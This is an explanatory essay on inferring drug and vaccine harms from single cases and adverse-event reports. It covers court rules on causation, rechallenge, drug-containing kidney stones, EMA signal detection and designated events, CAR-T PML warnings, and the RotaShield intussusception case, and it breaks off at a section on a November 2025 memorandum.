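People who sue in American courts over an illness they blame on a chemical or drug usually have to prove both that the substance can cause the illness (general causation) and that it caused theirs (individual causation), as Sanders, Faigman and colleagues explain in *Differential Etiology*. Studies of groups directly address only general causation.

*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that American federal judges use for scientific evidence, explains how some courts use a study of a group to decide what caused one person's disease. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, it caused more than half of the cases among exposed people, so it more probably than not caused the plaintiff's, which is enough for a civil claim. This reasoning requires a sound study and a plaintiff who resembles the people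 in it. If the study found a relative risk of 2.5, for example, a plaintiff with half the exposure of those people may have less than double the risk.

These doubts matter much less for a signature disease. The excess among vinyl chloride workers was 400-fold. If a particular worker had only a hundredth of the average added risk, his relative risk would still be about 5, and the probability that vinyl chloride caused his cancer would be about 80%.

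Green and colleagues define a signature disease more strictly, as one that does not occur without the exposure. Their examples are asbestosis and vaginal adenocarcinoma in young women exposed to DES before birth. The new edition of the manual, published at the end of 2025, repeats both. Schachtman Law objects that the cancer existed before doctors gave DES to pregnant women and still occurs in young women who were not exposed. Herbst's figures support the objection, since eight of the 66 mothers had a negative history of exposure and all eight are unlikely to have been mistaken.

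The error hardly matters for a woman whose mother's records show DES, because the drug is overwhelmingly the most likely cause of her cancer either way. It matters for a woman without records. Under the strict definition, her cancer alone would prove that her mother took the drug, while under the looser one it only makes this likely, and how likely depends on when and where she was born. A woman born after doctors had stopped giving DES in pregnancy could not have been exposed, however typical her cancer.

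Even when a disease clearly points to one substance, a court may be unable to tell which supplier is liable, because the disease doesn't identify the company that supplied it. *Tort Law* (2017), a case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses *Haskins v. 3M*, in which two former Navy men with mesothelioma sued suppliers of asbestos products used on their ships. Their medical expert testified that every exposure at work had added to the total dose and so helped cause the disease. The federal judge found the underlying science largely uncontroversial, but he excluded the testimony because he wanted evidence that each defendant's asbestos was a substantial part of the men's total exposure, and the expert had considered the exact amounts irrelevant.

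The case note criticised the ruling for demanding proof that science may be unable to provide. Nobody can say which fibres started a cancer, and few plaintiffs can measure how much asbestos they breathed on a ship decades ago. The judge also had a point, because the expert's theory would make every supplier responsible, however little asbestos its products released. Medical evidence could not settle the dispute, because both sides accepted that asbestos could cause the harm and disagreed about how to divide responsibility for it.

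Courts can also accept a cause without group studies. Green and colleagues cite *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi*, in which an appeal court allowed an expert to testify about an illness that began soon after exposure, after he had ruled out the other known causes. He had no epidemiological study linking the substance to the illness, so he relied on what happened to the plaintiff when the exposure stopped and when it resumed.

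## When can a single patient settle the question?

Like the expert in *Westberry*, doctors sometimes have to judge a cause from one patient. They can do this without knowing the background rate if the harm returns with a second dose or if the injury carries physical traces of its cause.

### The second dose

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, reviewed the suspected reactions first reported in four leading medical journals in 1963. He accepted five because the reaction returned when patients took the drug again, and three of the five each concerned a single patient. One patient developed Henoch–Schönlein purpura, an inflammation of small blood vessels, on streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Another had pancreatitis and meningitis on the antibiotic sulphamethizole, and the third became short-sighted on tetracycline, also an antibiotic.

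Venning called rechallenge the most satisfactory way to establish a cause, whether it happened by chance or a doctor arranged it for ethically sound reasons. But he looked for later confirmation only for reports he doubted, so his review doesn't show how often a positive rechallenge is misleading.

How much a rechallenge adds depends on how often the illness would have returned anyway. The invented migraine patient went deaf again on the day of her second dose. If someone who has gone deaf once has a 1 in 10 chance of a relapse in the next year, the chance of a relapse on that day is 1 in 3,650. If the tablet always has this effect on her, the likelihood ratio is 3,650, and an assessor who began with odds of 1 to 100 that the tablet was the cause would end with odds of about 36 to 1. If her hearing failed every fortnight without the tablet, the likelihood ratio would be only about 14. The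 assessor still needs a relapse rate, but it is the patient's own, which her medical history may supply.

Even if each of the five Copenhagen patients who took practolol again had a 1 in 10 chance of a flare-up within three days, all five would relapse by coincidence only once in 100,000 times. Repeated relapses can rule out chance but not the effect of a patient's expectations, so Aronson and Hauben give more weight to a rechallenge if the patient doesn't know she is receiving the drug again. They cite a report of acute back pain during infusions of amiodarone, a heart drug.

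They also recommend comparison with a placebo, which can remove the need for a background rate. Suppose a patient takes six capsules on separate occasions, three with the drug and three with placebo, in a random order that neither she nor her doctor knows. There are 20 possible orders. If her symptom follows all three drug capsules and none of the placebos, the chance of such a match with a harmless drug is 1 in 20. More capsules would give a stronger result, but the method suits only mild and passing symptoms, since few patients would agree to repeat a serious one such as deafness.

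Rechallenge is useless when the harm is permanent. New scarring would go unnoticed in an eye that is already scarred, and a child born without arms cannot be exposed in the womb again. Rechallenge is also impractical for harms that take years to appear, such as the bowel disease that practolol caused, and unethical if the reaction could kill.

A negative rechallenge can also mislead. A patient who gets a rash only from a drug combined with strong sunlight might take the drug again in winter and stay well.

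### A stone made of the drug

Aronson and Hauben argued in 2006 that a well-documented report can be convincing even if the patient is never given the drug again. They described four types of harm that need no confirming study: the drug forms part of the lesion, the site or pattern of the injury points to the drug, a physical test reproduces the damage, or the patient caught an infection from the product.

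A lesion can contain the drug itself, as some kidney stones do. Triamterene, a diuretic prescribed for high blood pressure and swelling, dissolves poorly in urine, and in a few patients it crystallises into stones. A laboratory can identify the crystals by infrared spectroscopy, using the wavelengths of infrared light they absorb. Daudon and Jungers (2004), in *Drug-Induced Renal Calculi*, describe triamterene as the leading cause of drug-containing stones in the 1970s.

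For this type, Aronson and Hauben require that doctors can reach and examine the lesion, and that the event could not have happened without the drug. A stone composed of triamterene meets both conditions. Diet, infection or an inherited tendency may help explain why a patient forms stones, but none of them can put triamterene into one. Yet the first such case would score only about 5 on the Naranjo scale, short of the 9 needed for "definite", because most of the points depend on timing, earlier reports and repeated doses.

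A stone with only a little triamterene in it is much weaker evidence. Aronson and Hauben point out that the stone may have formed for other reasons before the drug crystallised onto it. They accept only stones made wholly or mainly of the drug or its metabolites, the substances the body converts it into. This excludes many cases. *Triamterene and renal lithiasis* (Carey, Beg and colleagues, 1984) reports that most stones containing triamterene are mixtures, and that few consist solely of the drug, its metabolites and a protein framework.

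Chemical analysis can also distinguish between two suspected drugs taken together. Waddell, Valovska and colleagues (2026), in *N4-Acetyl-Sulfamethoxazole Bladder Stones Caused by Trimethoprim-Sulfamethoxazole Prophylaxis*, describe two patients, including an 80-year-old man on long-term amoxicillin and a combined antibiotic containing sulfamethoxazole. Both drugs can form stones, so his prescription dates could not have shown which one was responsible. His stones consisted of a metabolite of sulfamethoxazole. He also had an enlarged prostate, which can stop the bladder from emptying fully, so the drug may not have been the only cause.

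Sometimes chemical analysis identifies a substance before anyone suspects it. *First reported stevia-containing human urinary calculi* describes several stones that a laboratory received in late 2024, which contained a substance it had not identified before. The substance was steviol, the molecular backbone of the sweetener stevia, and the investigators then looked into what the patients had been eating and drinking. Nobody had chosen these cases for their exposure to stevia, so the shared finding is much better evidence than it would be among spontaneous reports.

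Some drugs cause stones without being present in them, by changing the chemistry of the urine. *Sulfamethoxazole-induced sulfamethoxazole urolithiasis* gives the example of topiramate, which lowers citrate in the urine and so contributes to stones made of calcium salts. A patient on topiramate may form a stone that looks like anyone else's, so doctors would have to compare users with non-users to connect it with the drug.

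### Leaks, sunlight and live vaccines

The site of an injury can identify the drug that caused it when the injury is at or very near the place where the drug was given. Some chemotherapy drugs destroy tissue around the needle site if they leak out of the vein during an infusion. Aronson and Hauben also mention mouth ulcers where a patient has held aspirin against the gum. Venning had already treated reactions at or near the site of administration as beyond doubt. He included one patient who developed peritonitis from a condom emulsion and eight whose skin lost colour where they had received hydrocortisone.

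The site of an injury may show that an injection caused it without showing which part of the injection was responsible. In Nicolau's syndrome, skin and the tissue beneath it die after an injection into a muscle. The cause is a blocked blood vessel, but researchers have not settled how much the needle, the volume of fluid and the drug each contribute. Some reactions to injected drugs may be allergies to latex in the bottle's stopper. Aronson and Hauben accept such cases as proof that the preparation as a whole caused the harm, but not that the drug itself did.

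Later researchers have applied the idea more loosely. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* counts two deaths as definitive, one within minutes of an injection of technetium fanolesomab, a radioactive agent for medical scans, and one immediately after intravenous bismuth tartrate. In both cases the evidence mentioned is the timing, which Aronson and Hauben had tried to avoid relying on. They acknowledge that such timing can be very persuasive. Its strength depends, however, on how likely the patient was to die at that moment anyway, because a gravely ill patient may die minutes after a harmless injection.

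Their example of damage that a physical test can reproduce is photosensitivity, in which a drug makes the skin react to light. Doctors can check for it with a photopatch test. They apply the drug to two areas of skin and the vehicle (the cream or liquid that carries it) to two others, then expose one area of each pair to ultraviolet light and keep the other dark. If only the area with both drug and light reacts, the drug alone did not irritate the skin, and the light and the vehicle are not enough to explain the reaction.

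The test is a small rechallenge with its own controls, and it is safe enough to use because it affects only a few patches of skin. Aronson and Hauben concede that it produces false negatives. It could also give a false positive if mild irritation from the drug and mild damage from the light add up to a visible reaction. A true positive shows that the drug and light can produce a reaction in this patient, but her doctor must still judge whether her earlier rash was the same reaction.

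When a product contains live microbes, doctors can look for those microbes in the patient. Doctors treat bladder cancer by putting BCG, a weakened bacterium also used as a tuberculosis vaccine, into the bladder. Aronson and Hauben cite a report of sepsis and liver inflammation after this treatment. They require proof that the organism in the patient is the same as the one in the product. This matters especially for mumps, because a vaccinated child may have caught the disease from a classmate, so they cite a genetic method for telling one vaccine strain of the virus from the wild strains.

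### What one patient proves about a drug

In a definitive case, individual causation establishes general causation. If triamterene formed this patient's stone, then triamterene can form stones.

A single case proves harm only from the source the physical evidence identifies. If bacteria from a contaminated batch infect a patient, the case proves that the batch was dangerous, but a properly made batch of the same drug may be harmless. A rash caused by a latex stopper is also no reason to avoid the drug in a latex-free container.

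A single case also cannot show how often the harm occurs. A patient with a pure triamterene stone might be one of 1,500 users or one of ten million. Aronson and Hauben say that studies with independent data are still necessary to measure the risk. Carey and colleagues put the incidence of stones made of triamterene and its metabolites at between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 2,000 patients on the drug. The patient's own doctor can switch her to another diuretic without knowing that figure, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the drug needs it, because the decision may depend on how common the stones are.

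The four types also leave out many important harms. Thalidomide left no deposit where a newborn's arm was missing, and no skin test could reproduce the scarring from practolol. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, an earlier letter about a different paper, Vandenbroucke (2006) observed that unexpected harms have unknown mechanisms by definition, and that many established ones remain unexplained years later. He thought repeated reports of a highly unusual event could be sufficient evidence. That argument depends on the event being rare, so it can cover thalidomide but would fail for a common illness such as kidney stones.

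Aronson and Hauben's types work even for common illnesses because the evidence is in the patient, so an assessor doesn't need to know how many other people have the condition. If a language model reproduced a private letter word for word, that would be similar evidence about the model's sources.

Daudon and Jungers estimate that drugs cause only 1 to 2% of urinary stones, so most stones in people taking triamterene would have other causes. In *Triamterene and Renal Stones*, Jick, Dinan and Hunter (1982) found that members of a large American health plan who were on triamterene were hospitalised with stones about as often as those on three other drugs. Laboratories had analysed stones from four triamterene users and found no triamterene in them. These results suggest that triamterene caused few additional serious stones, but they are consistent with the rare stones made of triamterene, which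 could not have formed without the drug.

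## What do regulators do with one or two reports of a serious event?

Few reports contain evidence as good as a stone made of the drug. Most describe an illness with several possible causes. EudraVigilance, the database of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups, on about 1.1 million patients, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Nobody could read them all closely, so regulators use software to pick out the combinations of drug and event that deserve attention. They also keep a short list of serious events that staff should review even if the software finds nothing unusual.

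### Comparing one drug with all the others

To calculate λ, the expected number of coincidental reports, an assessor needs to know how many people took the drug. A database of reports doesn't contain that number, so the software compares one drug's reports with the reports about all other drugs. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that most of the other drugs don't cause the event, so the share of their reports that mention it should reflect how often it happens to people taking any medicine. A much higher share for one drug, which statisticians call disproportionality, suggests that the drug may be causing it.

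Suppose a database holds 300 reports about the invented migraine tablet and a million about other drugs.

| | Sudden deafness | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine tablet | a = 3 | b = 297 | 300 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 0.01 ÷ 0.002 = 5.

Deafness makes up 1% of the tablet's reports and 0.2% of the others, so its share is five times as high. With only three reports, though, the ratio could be high by luck. Regulators therefore often use the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, which is

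PRR × e^(−1.96s), where s = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)].

Here s is about 0.57 and the lower bound is 1.6. If the tablet had 30 reports of deafness among 3,000, the ratio would still be 5, but the lower bound would rise to 3.5.

The software flags a combination if the lower bound exceeds a threshold, usually 1, and there are enough reports, customarily at least three. The tablet just passes. EMA advises against setting the threshold above 1, because regulators might then miss harms that increase the risk only modestly. It prefers to reduce false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports.

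A flag is only a reason to read the reports. A PRR of 5 doesn't mean the tablet makes deafness five times as likely, although EMA cites research in which drugs with higher ratios tended to have higher relative risks in formal studies. In 2025 the European system produced 14,555 of these statistical summaries for 2,799 active substances, about half of them monthly and the rest every three or six months.

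### What the software misses

Suppose a new drug has only 25 reports and two of them describe sudden deafness. The PRR is 40 and its lower bound is above 10, but the software doesn't flag the drug because it requires at least three reports of the same event. Without that requirement, it would flag huge numbers of single reports, since almost any rare event looks disproportionate when a drug has so few reports.

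For a drug that few people take, the third report may take years to arrive. If 5,000 patients a year take a drug that deafens one in 1,000, it will deafen five people a year. If doctors report 10% of these cases, the regulator will receive one report every two years and wait about six years for the third. By then the drug will have deafened about 30 people. EMA recommends a lower minimum number of reports for children, because there are fewer reports about them.

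Reports about other events can also hide a harm. If a newspaper story about nausea prompts 2,700 extra reports about the migraine tablet, none of them mentioning deafness, the share that mention it falls from 1% to 0.1%. The PRR drops from 5 to 0.5, although the three reports of deafness are unchanged.

Many reports of the same event for another drug can also hide a signal, which statisticians call masking. Suppose the database also held 8,000 reports of deafness caused by an old antibiotic. Deafness would then make up about 1% of the reports on other drugs, and the tablet's PRR would be about 1. Analysts can reduce masking by comparing reports within one age group or region, which works well in large international databases. In a small database, each group may contain too few cases to be useful.

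### The list of designated events

EMA published its list of designated medical events in August 2016. Mezher (2016), in *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring*, counted 62 terms, including anaphylactic shock, blindness, hepatic failure, pancreatitis, pulmonary hypertension and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that kills within minutes. EMA says it reviews the list in light of experience, but the list still had 62 terms in January 2023.

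When EMA published the list, it said that drugs of several different classes often cause these events. According to EMA's *Signal management*, the list doesn't cover problems specific to one product, or conditions that are common in the general population.

The 62 terms belong to a longer list of important medical events, which had 7,525 terms in January 2023. An event only has to be serious to be on the longer list, meaning broadly that it can kill, threaten life, put someone in hospital, disable them or cause a birth defect. Mezher reports that the list includes every malignant tumour but leaves out non-malignant cysts and polyps. EMA's *Inclusion/exclusion criteria for the “Important Medical Events” list* (2020) describes the list as guidance to help regulators and companies classify and analyse reports. Regulators can also use it to filter the software's flags, so that doctors don't spend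 time on trivial complaints.

The seriousness of an event does not make it more likely that a drug caused it. EMA points out that giving priority to every report of a death may produce many false alarms. A single report deserves special attention only if the event is both serious and one that medicines often cause.

A single report of a common condition is weak evidence against a drug, because many users would develop the condition anyway, so the list leaves such conditions out. But a drug can do more harm by raising the risk of a common condition than by causing a rare one. If a condition affects one person in 500 each year and a drug raises the risk by half, the drug will cause 1,000 extra cases a year among a million users. A drug that causes a very rare disease in one user in 10,000 will cause 100. The list can help regulators notice the second drug, but they will usually need a formal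 study to find the harm from the first, which is ten times as great.

The 62 terms also differ in how strongly they point to a drug. The main reason EMA's guideline gives for listing an event is a high prior probability that a drug caused it, since medicines cause most cases of some conditions. But the guideline also allows regulators to add events that are too important to miss. Ventricular fibrillation often results from heart disease, so one report of it in a patient with a damaged heart is weak evidence against any drug.

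Even when a drug probably caused the event, it may not have been the new drug. If a patient with liver failure was taking five drugs and doctors already knew that two of them could damage the liver, the report is weak evidence that any of the other three caused the failure.

### From the report to the committee

EMA recommends that an assessor see any report of a designated event, whatever the statistics show, and give it priority for clinical review. The assessor doesn't have to conclude that the drug caused the event.

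If a doctor reported that a 40-year-old woman developed liver failure six weeks after starting a new drug, the assessor would consider the timing, other possible causes and, if she stopped taking the drug, whether she improved. The assessor would then look for similar cases in the database and in journals.

If there are only two reports, the assessor must also make sure that they concern different patients. A duplicate would halve the evidence, though it would hardly matter among 500 reports. A doctor may report the same case to the regulator and to the company, and then publish it in a journal. In 2025 EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and created 106,666 merged reports.

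If the signal passes these checks, a member of EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee or a lead national regulator must confirm it before the full committee considers it. The committee can decide no action is needed, ask the company for more data or a study, or recommend a change to the drug's official product information. It can also recommend urgent restrictions or start a wider review of the drug.

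Few suspicions reach the committee. In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals about centrally authorised medicines, drawn from software flags, journals and other regulators. They closed 894 without taking them further, kept 99 under watch and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. Only 33 (2.7%) went to the committee. National regulators contributed another 27, and 26 of the 60 led to changes in the product information. One of the 26 concerned anaphylactic reactions to datopotamab deruxtecan, a cancer drug. These totals cover every kind of event, not only designated ones.

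Companies have had even less success. From 2018 to 2025, a European pilot required some companies to search EudraVigilance for signals about their own products. They sent regulators 61 notifications, and only one led to an assessment by the committee. The pilot ended when new European rules came into force.

### Does the list make regulators faster?

If the list worked as intended, regulators should act sooner, and after fewer reports, on designated events than on other events. In 2024 a team from the University of Oxford and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre tested this using an earlier review of signals published between 1986 and 2020. They excluded signals from papers that were only testing new statistical methods, which left 919 signals about events on EMA's list and 3,601 about other events. For each signal, they counted the matching reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global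 database, up to the year before the signal was communicated.

| | Designated events | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 919 | 3,601 |
| Median number of reports | 15 | 20 |
| Middle half of signals | 6–38 reports | 6–84 reports |
| Median completeness score | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The completeness score is 1 for a report that includes the patient's age and sex, the dose, the time between starting the drug and falling ill, the outcome and several other details, and it falls for each missing item. Reports of designated events were slightly more complete than other reports, and signals for those events were based on slightly fewer reports. A randomly chosen signal for a designated event would have fewer reports than a randomly chosen signal for another event 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

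The median of 15 reports is five times the customary minimum of three, although a single report of a striking designated event might justify a signal. A quarter of the signals in each group had six reports or fewer, so signals for designated events did not rest on fewer reports than the others at the low end, where the list should matter most.

Signals for the designated events were not communicated any faster either. In both groups, the median time from the first report to the communication of the signal was nine years in the main results but ten in the summary. The median time from the third report was seven years in both groups. After reporting became disproportionate, communication took a median of six more years.

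Report quality was much more closely linked to speed. For designated events, the median time was two years when the average completeness score was above 0.8, nine years when it was between 0.47 and 0.8, and ten years when it was lower. For other events, the medians were three, eight and ten years. The researchers concluded that the list may not be having its intended effect, and suggested that more complete reports might shorten the delay and reduce the number of reports needed.

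But the study is a weak test of the list. EMA published the list only in 2016, so regulators were not working from it for most of the period studied. The signals also came from many sources besides European regulators, and about a third of those for designated events came from disproportionality analyses, which normally require several reports. The results show that designated events were not generally handled faster between 1986 and 2020, but they don't show what happened in Europe once regulators began using the list.

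The researchers also warned that VigiBase may have held more cases than the assessors used. For example, an assessor in one country might have acted on two local reports while VigiBase held 15 from around the world. The study would then have counted 15, overstating the evidence behind the signal.

The link between complete reports and speed may also exist partly because delay lowers the completeness score. A signal communicated after two years may rest on a few carefully written cases, while one that goes unnoticed for ten years may accumulate many thin reports that lower the average. Complete reports probably help, because an assessor can't judge timing without the dates, but better reports would not necessarily cut a ten-year delay to two. The score also measures only whether the boxes are filled in, so a complete report can still leave out the test result that would have settled the diagnosis.

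### Five cases of a brain infection

European regulators can act on a handful of cases. At its meeting of 10–13 February 2025, EMA's committee considered a signal of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that can be fatal, after treatment with three cancer products. According to the minutes (EMA, 2025), EMA staff had found five cases in EudraVigilance and the literature during routine signal detection. The minutes don't show whether the designated list played a part.

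Kymriah, Abecma and Carvykti are CAR-T therapies. Doctors take some of a patient's immune cells, have them modified to attack the cancer, and put them back. PML develops when a weakened immune system lets the JC virus, which many people carry harmlessly, become active in the brain. The treatment could plausibly cause this, but so could the cancer, earlier drugs that suppress the immune system, or the chemotherapy patients receive before the cells. PML is rare enough that the cases stood out, but the cases alone could not establish which of these was responsible.

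The committee gave the companies 60 days to review every case, including related conditions such as a positive test for the JC virus, and allowed 90 days to assess their answers. On 10 July it recommended adding a warning to the product information for all three products. The wording in EMA's *PRAC recommendations on signals* (2025) states that patients have developed PML after treatment and that they had also received other drugs that suppress the immune system. The warnings for Kymriah and Carvykti mention deaths, but the one for Abecma does not. The companies had two months from publication of the recommendation to apply for the change.

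The wording doesn't state that the products cause PML, and it mentions another possible cause. The warning is still useful because CAR-T therapies are known to affect the nervous system in other ways, and a doctor might mistake the first signs of PML for one of those effects. If she knows about the reported cases, she can test for the virus. The warning does little harm and doesn't take the treatment away from anyone, so it needs less evidence than a withdrawal would.

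The procedure can be slower when there are fewer cases or the illness is less urgent. At the February meeting the committee also considered two cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, after treatment with Abecma. It asked the company to cover the cases in its next periodic safety report, and the assessment was still open at the end of the year. When there are more cases, the committee may not need to inquire further. It considered 83 cases of high blood ammonia, some with effects on the brain, in patients taking the cancer drug regorafenib, and judged the evidence sufficient for a new warning straight away.

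Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), reached the same decision about PML six months after the Europeans and published its judgement of the cases. PMDA's *Summary of Investigation Results* (2026) lists nine patients. The agency considered a causal link reasonably possible in two of the five Carvykti cases and two of the three Kymriah cases, but could not establish a link in the only Abecma case.

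PMDA still required the warning for Abecma, although it could not attribute any case to the product. Other CAR-T products in Japan already carried a PML warning, and published research suggested a link between this type of treatment and PML, so PMDA expected that cases attributable to Abecma would eventually appear.

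## How have vaccine harms been judged from voluntary reports?

The cancer treatments behind the PML warnings go to small numbers of very ill people. A vaccine can reach millions of healthy people within months, and some of them will fall ill or die soon after a dose for unrelated reasons. If 100 million people with the average American death rate, nine in 1,000 a year, each receive a dose on a random day, the number who die within two days by coincidence is

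100,000,000 × 0.009 × 2/365 ≈ 4,900.

The true number would be somewhat lower, because people who are close to death seldom go for a vaccination.

Until 2026, American reports of such events went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, or VAERS. Ron Johnson (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the health secretary in May 2026 that VAERS held 39,077 reports of deaths after covid-19 vaccination, 9,329 of them within two days. He thought the raw number should have been enough to raise the alarm. But about 190 million doses would be followed by that many deaths within two days by coincidence, and manufacturers had distributed 1.4 billion doses of the two main vaccines in the United States. The count doesn't show that the vaccines were safe either, since nobody knows how many deaths went unreported.

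Johnson also describes how an FDA data-mining expert warned senior officials in March 2021 that reports about other products were hiding signals, a problem called masking. Her newer method found 49 cases of extreme masking and more than 20 additional signals, including one for pulmonary infarction, lung damage that usually follows a blood clot. But several large population studies have since found no link between the mRNA vaccines and clots in the lung.

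Assessors therefore usually count only the events in a risk window, the period after a dose when the vaccine could plausibly cause the harm. They use the length of that period as the time window in the formula for λ.

### Fifteen babies and a rotavirus vaccine

RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in the autumn of 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and at the time it put about 50,000 young American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in babies who had taken the vaccine. In this condition one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. All 15 babies recovered, but eight needed surgery.

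Unvaccinated babies get intussusception too. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) used New York hospital records from before the vaccine to estimate the background rate at 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, or about one baby in 2,000. This rate is at least 18 times the highest plausible rate of phocomelia before thalidomide, so intussusception was too common for a few cases to stand out.

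CDC chose a risk window of one week after any dose. The manufacturer estimated that babies had received 1.5 million doses by 1 June, so

λ = 1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000 ≈ 14.7.

VAERS had reports of 11 babies who had taken a dose before that date and fell ill within the week, which was below the expected number.

That comparison assumes doctors reported every case. If they reported half, λ would be about 7.3, and 11 or more reports would occur by chance one time in eight. If they reported 10%, λ would be about 1.5 and the chance would be roughly 1 in 2 million. Nobody had measured the share of cases that doctors reported, so the 11 reports could have been strong evidence of harm or no evidence at all.

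The intervals between dose and illness gave better evidence.

| Days from dose to first symptoms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the vaccine were harmless, a baby would be about as likely to fall ill in the third week after a dose as in the first. Of the 13 babies who fell ill within three weeks, 12 did so in the first. If cases were spread evenly, the chance of at least 12 falling in the first week would be about 1 in 59,000.

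Reporting bias could explain some of the pattern, because doctors are more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given last month. But that bias should also produce reports from the first two days, and there were none. Eleven of the 12 first-week cases began on days three to five. If the 12 cases had been spread evenly over the week, the chance of at least 11 falling within any three consecutive days would be about 1 in 300. A short delay is also biologically plausible, because the live virus in the vaccine needs time to multiply in the bowel.

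Thirteen of the 15 babies had taken only their first dose. This fits a harm caused by a baby's first encounter with the virus, but many babies had not yet reached their second dose, which weakens this evidence.

Intussusception was already a suspected reaction to the vaccine before CDC read the reports. In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated babies had it, against one of 4,633 who did not get the vaccine. The difference was not statistically significant, but three of the five had fallen ill six or seven days after a dose. The package insert therefore listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and the government's advisers had asked for monitoring. McBride had to choose which birth defect to consider after seeing the babies, so his calculation was open to the objection that he had picked one defect out of many, which hardly applies to CDC.

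### What the hospital records added

CDC then turned to hospital records, which include unreported cases and cases in unvaccinated babies. At Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in northern California, babies had received 16,627 doses. The rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infants a year, compared with 45 in unvaccinated babies. After adjustment for age, the risk was 5.7 times as high, with a confidence interval of 0.7 to 50. The rate of 314 was based on a single case.

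In Minnesota, three babies developed intussusception within a week of a dose. At the New York rate, about 0.5 cases would be expected, and the chance of three or more is under 2%. The Minnesota rate was 292 per 100,000, close to Kaiser's. The intervals between dose and illness agreed less well, because none of Minnesota's five vaccinated babies with intussusception fell ill before day six.

If the true rate was about 300 per 100,000, the 1.5 million doses would have produced about 86 cases within a week. The 11 reports would then be about one case in eight, which is ordinary under-reporting.

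CDC concluded that the evidence suggested, but did not establish, that the rotavirus vaccine caused intussusception. On 16 July 1999, it recommended that doctors temporarily stop giving the vaccine, according to its *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Waiting would do little harm to American children because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected more data before then.

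The larger study, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001), compared 429 babies who had had intussusception with 1,763 matched babies who had not. Of the babies with intussusception, 17.2% had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the others. Without further adjustment, the odds ratio is about 1.4, which is small enough that confounding could explain it. But for days three to 14 after the first dose, the odds ratio was 21.7, with a confidence interval from 9.6 to 48.9.

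A second analysis compared each baby's risk in that window with the same baby's risk at other times, so lasting differences between families could not distort the result. The risk in the window was 29.4 times as high. The second dose also raised the risk, but by less.

By the formula (RR − 1)/RR, an odds ratio of 1.4 means that the vaccine caused about 30% of the cases in vaccinated babies, and an odds ratio of 21.7 means that it caused about 95% of the cases in the window. The vaccine therefore very probably harmed a Colorado baby in the VAERS reports who fell ill five days after a first dose, while the Californian baby's illness after 59 days was probably a coincidence.

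CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* later estimated that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 babies. About five in 10,000 babies have intussusception in their first year without the vaccine, so it raised a baby's risk over that year by only 20 to 40%. Doctors who looked at the year as a whole could easily have missed the increase.

The vaccine is no longer sold in the United States, but researchers kept disputing the size of the harm. WHO's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* lists a 2003 reappraisal that challenged the initial conclusions and a 2005 paper on the role of age at vaccination. A comparison that ignored age could be misleading. In Minnesota, the vaccinated babies with intussusception had a median age of four months and the unvaccinated ones seven, and at Kaiser, adjusting for age cut the ratio from about 7 to 5.7. The decision to stop was also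 specific to the United States. Rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide, so the same one or two cases per 10,000 could be an acceptable risk in a country where many babies died of the virus.

### Clots with too few platelets

One harm of the covid-19 vaccines was easier to recognise because it was unusual in itself. Blood clots alone would have been harder to link to the vaccines, because they are common without vaccination. FDA staff cite estimates of 53 to 162 cases of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, per 100,000 people a year. At those rates, 10 million people would have between 100 and 310 cases in the week after a dose by coincidence.

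In March and April 2021, some Americans who had received Johnson & Johnson's vaccine developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and had very few platelets. Platelets are the blood cells that start a clot, so a shortage normally leads to bleeding. Doctors named the combination thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome. The name let them distinguish a few unusual cases from the many ordinary clots, as the word phocomelia had done for birth defects.

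Doctors could also use a laboratory test to check whether a patient had the new illness or an ordinary clot, without relying on the date of the dose. The test looks for antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. Most patients with the syndrome have these antibodies, which activate platelets and use them up.

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine carried its genetic instructions into cells in a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus. Pfizer's and Moderna's used messenger RNA (mRNA) and no virus. FDA staff associate the syndrome with the adenovirus vaccine, and the evidence they cite favours rejecting a causal link with the mRNA vaccines. If publicity or the stress of vaccination had produced the cases, they should have appeared after both types of vaccine.

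### The memorandum of November 2025

Studies with comparison groups have established that the mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in teenage boys and young men. The American labels have mentioned this risk since 2021, but they did not mention deaths. Myocarditis also has other causes, mainly viruses, so the dispute was about whether myocarditis caused by the vaccines had killed particular children.

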